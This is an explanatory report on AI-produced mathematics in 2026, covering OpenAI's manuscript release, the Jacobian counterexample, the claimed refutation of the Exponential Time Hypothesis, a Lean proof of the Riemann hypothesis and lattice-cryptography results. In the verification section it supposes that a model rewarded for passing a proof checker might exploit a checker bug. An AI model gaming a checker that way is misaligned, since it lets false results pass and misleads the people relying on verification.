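The 722 manuscripts followed on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

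That is about one family for every 11 problems, but it is not a success rate. Some families report only progress on a problem, and outsiders do not know how many weaker or faulty results OpenAI left out. Checking could also greatly reduce the number, as it did with Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems.

Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American a single agent had produced nearly all of them from a single prompt. This would mean they took far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and nobody outside the company can run the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more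 results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate them.

Two of the most striking results did not follow the fixed procedure. One is a claim that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A person edited that paper for readability.

The other concerns the Hodge conjecture, which is also one of Clay's seven problems. The conjecture is that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. OpenAI claims a proof only for CM abelian varieties, a class with unusually many symmetries, so the full conjecture would remain open. Because this result was an exception, the three-hour average doesn't indicate how much computing or human help it took.

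### Errors, Lean proofs and earlier literature

OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and promised to correct them quickly while keeping the old versions public. Almost immediately, on 7 October, it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs, and others clarified the conditions under which a result holds.

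Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release. This figure probably understates the total because it includes only errors that came to light within a day. There seems to be no similar count of manuscripts that outside experts have confirmed, or of results they have traced to earlier papers. The 719 remaining manuscripts are therefore mostly unverified claims, some of them with strong computer evidence.

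Sources disagree on how many results have Lean proofs. Techno-Science reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had one, while Elbadil reports that 42 per cent of the proofs lacked one. If each family has one main result, either about 156 or about 216 of the 372 main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI has said it will add more Lean proofs.

News reports also disagreed about the experts' verdict. Engadget said a new advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results. International Business Times reported that the group had described the batch as including solutions to hundreds of open questions but had not endorsed the findings. The second account is more plausible, since the group's nine members could hardly have refereed 722 manuscripts in two weeks.

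An earlier OpenAI release is a reason to search the literature carefully. In August the company published a paper of nearly 250 pages with ten results by Astra, and said that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results relied on recently published ideas that the paper didn't properly cite. This is less serious than the mistake of October 2025, when OpenAI staff presented other people's solutions as new. The August results could still be new theorems, but OpenAI exaggerated how far they went beyond existing work.

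### The mathematicians' advice

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a statement on AI in mathematics on 11 September. They complained that laboratories often announced solutions too hastily to write a proper paper or cite earlier work. They also argued that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the subject.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Tim Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist who had signed the statement. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

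The panel asked mathematicians how laboratories should release results and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then advises those that do so anyway. OpenAI followed this advice only in part. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026) summarise much of the advice.

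| The panel's advice | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Used an unreleased model and plans further tests |
| Publish results promptly | Published 15 days after announcing more than 100 solutions |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Disclose the computing used | Gave estimates and an average, but no figure for each problem |
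| Use an independent repository | Used GitHub and is looking for a community-run alternative |
| Pay for people to study the results | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, opposed any such release. AHM (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The panel also warned of a two-tier system in which laboratories with private models get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

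Woit proposes, more modestly, that anyone who uses AI agents publish a detailed account of how they obtained the result, as experimental scientists do. One commenter objected that a computer-checked proof is already easier to reproduce than most mathematics, and that nobody asks a human author to reproduce an inspiration. Woit replied that reproducibility was not his concern, and that mathematicians need to know what the new tools can do and how to use them. Such an account would also help settle disputes like Buckmaster's.

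### Publishing at once or choosing reviewers first

OpenAI in effect gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts as raw research data and left them to find out which results are correct. There is a good case for releasing such work quickly. A doctoral student may be spending years on a problem that a company has already solved, and specialists cannot find mistakes in a paper they have not seen. The first corrections came within a day. Secrecy also encourages rumours, and a rumour started the race over Navier–Stokes.

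The objection is that OpenAI leaves the checking to others. It gets the headlines on the day of release, while unpaid experts spend months finding out whether it deserved them. The second round of First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 specialists. Lean can save only part of this work. According to Elbadil, Terence Tao has complained that the people who write the prompts don't understand the results or engage with the field.

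OpenAI changed its approach for its next batch, on 26 October, by naming expert reviewers in advance. The batch included a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption in computer science. The reviewers for that claim were Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to formulate the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT. A group led by the physicist David Gross was to review a separate result in physics.

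Asking the people who know a problem best is a sensible way to find a fatal mistake quickly. But Enter.co reports that the advisory panel had recommended a day earlier against the practice because it creates unequal access. A reviewer who sees an important proof early can start working on its consequences before others. The company also decides who gets that advantage, which gives mathematicians a reason to stay on good terms with it.

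Access was more unequal for some results than for others. OpenAI says its model found the argument against the hypothesis on 16 October, and it published the proof ten days later, so any head start was short. The full text of the physics result was not yet public when OpenAI announced its reviewers, so other physicists could not check it.

The three computer scientists wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all the raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. This answers much of the objection if everyone receives the data when the reviewers do. A laboratory could go further by releasing the proof to everyone at once and giving the money for checking it to an outside body that would choose the reviewers.

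## Computer-checked claims on the Jacobian, Exponential Time and Riemann conjectures

Computers can do some of the checking that OpenAI's releases left to mathematicians, but how much depends on the claim. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that fits in a social media post, and anyone with some algebra and patience can confirm it. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. The experts organising a review had apparently not published a verdict by early December. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Several independent programs have accepted the proof, but no person fully understands it.

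### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, calculating each entry with a polynomial. One example sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²), and subtracting *x*² from the second number undoes it. A polynomial map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map scales the area or volume of a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, because neighbouring points go to different places.

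In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The conjecture is hard because the map might still send two distant points to the same place. This can happen with functions that are not polynomials. For example, the derivative of *e*^*z* is never zero, but the function has the same value at *z* and *z* + 2π*i*. In one dimension the conjecture is easy, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero derivative is a straight line. Nobody had settled it in two or more dimensions.

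Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, posted a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), has the same image. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

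It remains to check that the determinant is constant. Write *t* = *xy*, *u* = 1 + *t* and *w* = *x*²*z*. When *x* is not zero, the three numbers become *a*/*x*², *b*/*x* and *cx*, where

*a* = *u*³*w* + *t*²*u*(4 + 3*t*), *b* = *t* + 3*u*²*w* + 3*t*²(4 + 3*t*), *c* = 2 − 3*t* − *w*.

The powers of *x* then cancel out of the determinant, which leaves

−2*a*(9*u*² − *b*′) + *a*′(3*u*²*c* − *b*) + *u*³(3*b* − *b*′*c*)

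where a prime marks the derivative with respect to *t*. The terms in *w*² from the three products are 12*u*⁴, −18*u*⁴ and 6*u*⁴, which add up to zero. The terms with a single *w* also cancel. The remaining terms have these coefficients:

| | 1 | *t* | *t*² | *t*³ | *t*⁴ | *t*⁵ | *t*⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 0 | 0 | −64 | −64 | 180 | 288 | 108 |
| Second product | 0 | 48 | 142 | −78 | −624 | −666 | −216 |
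| Third product | −2 | −48 | −78 | 142 | 444 | 378 | 108 |
| Sum | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the determinant is −2 whenever *x* is not zero. Since it is a polynomial, it is also −2 at *x* = 0, and the conjecture is false. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

### How Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample

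According to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), Alpöge gave the conjecture to Claude Fable 5 while watching a football final, after a friend named Akhil had brought it up. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed the result. Its correctness is settled, much like that of the prime factors of RSA-896.

The formula does not show how the model found it, but blind search is unlikely. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, says the construction looks like "a massive miracle" when its coefficients are counted. The determinant of a map of degree seven could have degree as high as 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the three polynomials in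 the map have 360.

The formula looked less miraculous within a day or so, after somebody posted a geometric explanation. On 21 July Tao published his own version for readers who know little algebraic geometry. He replaces ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent surface-like object in five dimensions, where it is easier to find a map that is reversible only locally. By his account, a few remarkable coincidences remain. Still, mathematicians had a reasonable idea of why the formula works almost at once, which has not happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

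### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition, or clause, gives up to three possibilities, at least one of which must hold, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible combinations of values.

A program can avoid trying them all because the clause above rules out one of the eight combinations of A, B and C. It can split the search into seven branches instead of eight and repeat this with other clauses, which takes about 1.91^*n* steps. Better algorithms have reduced the base to about 1.31, so 100 variables take roughly 2^39 steps instead of 2^100.

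The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed around 25 years ago, would limit such progress. It implies that the base cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, so no algorithm solves every case of 3-SAT in subexponential time. A running time is subexponential if its exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, as in 2^√*n*, which still grows faster than any polynomial. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a claim that computers must try nearly every possible answer. That is too strong, since an algorithm with a base of 1.31 takes far fewer steps.

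Hundreds of papers rely on ETH to show that some other problem is hard. They typically prove that a fast algorithm for a problem about networks or databases would give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. If ETH is false, these proofs are still valid, but they no longer show that the other problems are hard. That would not make the problems easy, since someone would still have to find a faster algorithm for each.

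### The bound in the paper and the bound in Lean

OpenAI claims to have a deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) that counts the solutions of a formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum length. The algorithm would also solve 3-SAT, because a formula has a solution if the count is not zero. Its memory use would grow only polynomially. According to Enter.co, OpenAI says it checked the proof in Lean on 17 October, the day after its model found the argument.

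The paper and the Lean proof give different running times. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, reports that the exponent in the paper is of order

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)

while the exponent in the Lean proof has (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Both exponents eventually become a vanishing fraction of *n*, so either bound would refute ETH. But Lean has not checked the sharper bound, which is the paper's main theorem.

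The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. The table shows the exponent divided by *n*, assuming base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, though the true constants may be larger. A value of 1 means no improvement on trying all 2^*n* combinations.

| Number of variables | Bound in the paper | Bound in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 | 4 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^4,096 | 0.19 | 2.25 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1 |
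| 2^1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so only the first two rows describe formulas that anyone could imagine writing down.

The day after the announcement, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every combination. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026), he found that the main text's algorithm tries every combination whenever a formula has fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the bound in the main theorem, does the same on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. OpenAI's paper does not state either threshold. Szeider published a short program that reproduces both in exact arithmetic, so readers can check his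 calculation without having to judge whether the proof is correct.

The new algorithm is therefore slower than those already in use on any formula that fits in a computer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ETH concerns only how the work grows. Google's factoring result has the same gap between asymptotic and concrete performance. A later algorithm might use the same idea with a far lower threshold. Ryan Williams, one of the reviewers, told AFP that the result opens the possibility of much more efficient computing, but stressed that it is still theoretical.

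### What it would mean for encryption

An attacker can write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT formula, much as GPT-5.5 wrote FEAL-4 as input for a solver. But the formula needs variables for the cipher's intermediate bits as well as for the key, so a formula for AES-128 has thousands of variables. At that size, OpenAI's algorithm would try every combination of their values, which is much more work than trying the 2^128 keys directly.

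Lattice schemes are more interesting in theory. Checking a guessed secret takes about *n*² multiplications for an ordinary lattice in *n* dimensions, but only about *n* log *n* for a structured one, so structured lattices give much shorter formulas. Even these are slightly too long, because with *n* log *n* variables the exponent in OpenAI's sharper bound grows faster than *n*, whereas the exponent of the usual lattice attacks is proportional to *n*. A subexponential attack on structured lattices therefore needs a more compact translation. If it uses OpenAI's algorithm unchanged, the threshold that Szeider calculated also applies to it. Such an attack could matter to theorists, but it would not break any key sooner.

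### The ETH review and Anthropic's claim

Szeider also read the theorem that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes and concluded that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound. This check is useful because the statement depends on formal definitions of a formula's encoding, a computing machine, its running time and its memory, and a mistake in any of them could make the theorem easier to prove than it looks. Popular AI listed these definitions among the things reviewers still had to examine.

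According to The Standard, which carried an interview by the news agency AFP, Anthropic announced on the same day as OpenAI that one of its models had also disproved ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams were then helping to organise an independent review of both companies' claims. Two separate proofs would be good evidence that the hypothesis is false, provided that their methods differ. The shared date is weaker evidence, since laboratories hear the same rumours and their models draw on the same papers.

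On current evidence, ETH is probably false. The Lean proof is strong evidence, and an outside specialist has confirmed that it addresses the right question. But far fewer independent checks have been made public than for the Riemann hypothesis, where dozens of people recompiled the proof within a day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. The sum has a finite value when the real part of *s* is above 1, and a standard method extends the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

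The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average density. A well-known formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. If the hypothesis is true, the formula gets roughly the first half of the count's digits right, however large the number is. A single zero off the line would eventually produce larger errors.

There had been smaller claims of AI progress on these zeros earlier in the year. Gulf News reports that in August Anthropic said an unreleased Claude model had improved a long-standing result related to the hypothesis, and stressed that it had not proved the hypothesis. The result concerned the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to be on the line. Brian Conrey showed in 1989 that this share is more than two-fifths. Even a proof that it is 100 per cent would not prove the hypothesis, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions making up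 a vanishing share of the zeros.

Alpöge's theorem allows no exceptions, so it makes the August result obsolete. It also implies OpenAI's October claim that no zeros have real part above 7/8. That claim no longer depends on the proof in OpenAI's manuscript, though the manuscript's method may still be of interest.

### From Stepanov's proof to a chain of theta lifts

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the main work began on 6 October, and he and Claude tried several approaches before a breakthrough on 15 November. A day later they had a more general theorem that also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in each digit.

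Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. The statement is that an equation has about as many solutions as expected when we keep only remainders after division by a prime. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so this limits the number of solutions.

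Stepanov differentiated the polynomial to show that a zero is repeated. Whole numbers have no derivative, so his method did not carry over to the original hypothesis. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives Claude's suggested length as the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument.

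Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". He has limited knowledge of higher-rank automorphic forms, which the proof uses. He described Claude's part of the argument from a machine-written summary, and warned in a footnote that his description "might make zero sense". If his account is accurate, the proof began as a collaboration, but its core came from the model. He is unusually well placed to judge this because he specializes in the subject, but he works for the company that makes Claude.

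The full argument exists only in Lean, in 175,187 files totalling 17,374,215 lines. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the figure of more than 250,000 pages, which Hindustan Times gave for a machine-generated written version, was a joke for which Alpöge later apologised.

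### Checking 17 million lines

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) appeared on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean eight days before Alpöge's release. It warns that Lean code from an AI is valuable evidence only after some tests, which nobody had yet applied systematically to OpenAI's October manuscripts. It estimates that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, which supports the lower of the two counts reported at the time. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew included Lean code.

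For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers applied the tests within about a day. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's standard mathematics library. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had urged caution over OpenAI's October results, kept a public log of his own checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files so that others can repeat them.

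The volunteers had to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib and was not written by Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work that put it there, and specialists had examined it long before anyone offered a proof. It says that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer (written as −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, starting from 0), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even where the actual zeta function is infinite. Head Topics reports that Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly worded definition would probably have caused problems in those derivations.

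They also had to confirm that the code compiles and proves this statement rather than a similar one. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and dozens of people obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib, then used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. To rule out tampering with Mathlib, Sutherland checked that 8,322 of its files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

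An author can also cheat by assuming what needs to be proved. Sutherland listed the axioms that the main theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones, with neither the hypothesis nor an unfinished step among them.

That leaves the possibility of a fault in Lean. Its developers repaired a bug in August that could have let a false proof through, and a model rewarded for passing the checker might find another. The volunteers therefore ran the exported proof through several checkers written separately in different programming languages.

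| Checker | Result in Sutherland's log on 20 November |
|---|---|
| nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Accepted every file, after he raised a step limit for five of them |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| Lean's own kernel, whole export | Still running |

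The last run was slow because Lean's kernel can use only one processor thread. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed the kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Con-leche adds another safeguard, because its developers have formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is consistent. An older version of con-leche could not process the file, but only because it did not support one of the definitions.

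Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped to examine its own work. This gives little reason to doubt the checks, because the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever starts them, and other people ran them too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes a similar point about the apparent circularity, explaining that a proof checker applies fixed rules literally, whereas a language model works by statistics.

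The theorem is now extremely unlikely to be false, because that would require either the same undetected fault in several separate checkers or specialists to have misread a one-line definition. The evidence is better than for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose written explanation differs from its Lean code in two places. Alpöge has published no written proof, so no such mismatch is possible.

### Experts and the prize

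Conrey told AFP on the day of the announcement, before he had seen a manuscript, that the proof was the biggest thing ever to happen in mathematics. He did not think any human had been about to find it, though he expected simpler proofs to follow. James Maynard, the Oxford mathematician who had found little to learn from the Navier–Stokes proof, was "super excited" about this one but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

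Some people were suspicious of the timing because Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Alpöge acknowledged that people could take a cynical view but denied that it was correct. Commercial motives are a good reason to check a company's claim carefully, but they cannot affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the institute had written its rules "in a pre-AI era". unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing reflects the institute's requirement of publication followed by a two-year wait, rather than doubts about the proof. It is unclear whether a collection of Lean files could count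 as a publication.

The theorem has no effect on encryption. Cryptographers already assumed the hypothesis was true when they estimated how hard it is to factor large numbers, and confirming it does not give them a faster method.

### Discovery without understanding

Impagliazzo was less cheerful than his two colleagues about the refutation of his hypothesis. He told AFP that he would have much preferred it to come from a human who could explain their thinking. When people solve a problem, he said, they also share their thought process, which is often worth more than the solution. He fears that AI will solve most of the problems and leave people to verify and explain the solutions, until AI can do that too.

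Williams felt vindicated because he had publicly doubted ETH for years. He thinks the field is entering a revolution and is well worth joining. Paturi expects people to keep choosing the questions and would encourage students to learn the tools. On the Riemann hypothesis, Nestor Guillen, a mathematician visiting New York University, liked Alpöge's openness about what he did not understand. He thought the exchange between Alpöge and Claude showed AI working "more like a tool" than a "machine god".

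Alpöge and Claude have certainly made a discovery in the narrow sense that mathematicians did not know whether the hypothesis was true, and now they do. Many can use the theorem without understanding its proof or knowing what a theta lift is. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a quick test for whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it always works only by assuming the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is now a theorem. A large number of other results that depended on the hypothesis are now proved too.

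Mathematicians had already accepted proofs too long for anyone to read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. But they understood their whole strategy and needed the computer only to check the cases. Alpöge does not yet understand parts of the strategy, so Impagliazzo's objection has more force here than it would against earlier computer proofs.

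The theorem is new, but without an explanation of the proof, mathematicians cannot follow the argument and compare it with earlier papers to judge how new its ideas are. For the same reason, they cannot yet apply Jiang and colleagues' test for a new concept, which is whether it simplifies problems other than those used to produce it. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that a proof could act as "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics. He added that it would have to be understood as well as correct.

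There is some reason to hope that people will come to understand these results. The Jacobian counterexample seemed miraculous for about a day, and by 22 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had drafted a guide to the methods in Alpöge's proof. A 17-million-line argument will take longer to understand than a 216-character formula. Much of its length may be routine detail that Lean requires and a human reader could skip, but nobody will know how much until someone writes a shorter version.

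Alpöge intends to write it. Other mathematicians could help more easily if they could ask the model about its reasoning, which Impagliazzo considers the closest substitute for a human author's explanation. They cannot yet, because Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that Anthropic has not released.

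## The lattice result of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, ten days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Unlike HAWK, which nobody had deployed, ML-KEM already protects a good deal of web traffic. The new algorithm does not put that traffic at risk, because at the key sizes in use it is vastly slower than older attacks, which are already far too slow to run. But it has made Anthropic and some outside experts less sure how long the standards will last.

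### Equations with small errors

Both standards rely on variants of learning with errors, or LWE. Somebody chooses a secret list of whole numbers, *s*, and publishes equations that *s* almost satisfies. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number *q*, so only remainders after division by *q* count. Each equation consists of a random list *a* and the value ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ + *e*, where ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and *e* is a small error (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025, *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*). The attacker has to find *s*.

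Suppose *q* is 17 and the secret is (3, 5). Without errors, two of the equations might be

2*s*₁ + 7*s*₂ = 7  and  5*s*₁ + 4*s*₂ = 1

because 41 and 35 leave remainders of 7 and 1. Multiplying the first by 4 and the second by 7, then subtracting, removes *s*₂ and leaves 7*s*₁ = 4. The solution is *s*₁ = 3, since 21 leaves a remainder of 4.

If each right-hand side is wrong by one, the attacker sees 8 and 0. The same steps then give 7*s*₁ = 15, and the attacker gets *s*₁ = 7 instead of 3. Multiplying the equations turned two errors of size 1 into an error of 11. An attacker could still try all 289 possible secrets in this example, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns. Elimination would multiply the errors so many times that the result would reveal nothing about the secret.

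The values that the left-hand sides can take form a lattice, and the published right-hand sides give a point close to the lattice but not on it. An attacker who could find the lattice point nearest to that point would remove the errors.

### What the structure saves

In an unstructured scheme, every coefficient is independent of the others, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need 262,144 random coefficients. A structured scheme gets several equations out of one short list. For example, the list (2, 7) can stand for the polynomial 2 + 7*x* and the secret for *s*₁ + *s*₂*x*, with the rule that *x*² = −1. Their product is

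(2*s*₁ − 7*s*₂) + (7*s*₁ + 2*s*₂)*x*

which supplies two equations with four coefficients, all from two numbers.

ML-KEM does the same with polynomials of *n* = 256 coefficients and the rule *x*^256 = −1. Its smallest version, ML-KEM-512, uses a two-by-two table of four such polynomials, which contains 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144. The rank, *k*, is the number of polynomials in the secret. The general problem is called Module-LWE, and the version with rank 1 is called Ring-LWE. ML-KEM comes in ranks 2, 3 and 4.

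Programs can regenerate random coefficients from a short seed, so users notice the saving from structured lattices mainly as shorter messages and faster arithmetic. Even with that saving, lattice methods take up a lot of space. Patton and Schwabe (2025) report in *Prepping for post-quantum* that two computers exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with ML-KEM-768, compared with 64 bytes for a modern elliptic-curve method. They also report that more than 35 per cent of the non-automated web traffic at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, already used post-quantum encryption in 2025.

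The disadvantage is that the coefficients follow a pattern that an attacker may be able to use. The attack on HAWK exploited a symmetry of the same kind of polynomial. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein describes an older example of this risk on the cr.yp.to blog (2026). A polynomial-time quantum attack breaks Craig Gentry's 2009 system for calculating on encrypted data if the system uses the same family of polynomials as ML-KEM. Bernstein had pointed out weaknesses in the underlying problem in 2014, and Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song published the details of the attack in 2025. The attack's speed depends on an unproven conjecture in number theory, though Bernstein considers the evidence for it overwhelming.

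ML-KEM seemed safe from such attacks because its rank is higher. In March 2026 the post-quantum cryptography company PQShield (2026) gave the prevailing view that attacks on the structure did no better than general methods at ranks 2, 3 and 4.

### The four papers

Anthropic's main paper challenges that view in theory. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the algorithm as a quantum attack on certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The algorithm is fast because it uses the kind of algebraic structure found in the standards. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows like a power of log *n*. The running time therefore grows more slowly than any exponential, such as 2^(0.3*n*), but faster than any polynomial.

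The other three papers concern lattices more generally. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that they cover how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Anthropic said the three papers had increased its confidence in unstructured lattices.

Results of this type can reassure cryptographers in two ways. They can show that every method of breaking a scheme could be converted into a solution to a long-studied problem, which means that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving that problem. They can also give a more exact estimate of how much computation the best attack needs, which leaves less room for a scheme to be weaker than its designers thought.

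Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The review group treats the findings on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those schemes can resist quantum computers.

### Why the standards escape the speed-up

Leaving out smaller factors, the Cryptography Incident Review Group gives the running time as

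*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*)

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. With base-2 logarithms this equals 2^(poly(*k*) · (log₂ *n*)²). If *k* stays the same, doubling *n* adds only 1 to log₂ *n*, so the exponent rises slowly. In the older attacks, the exponent roughly doubles.

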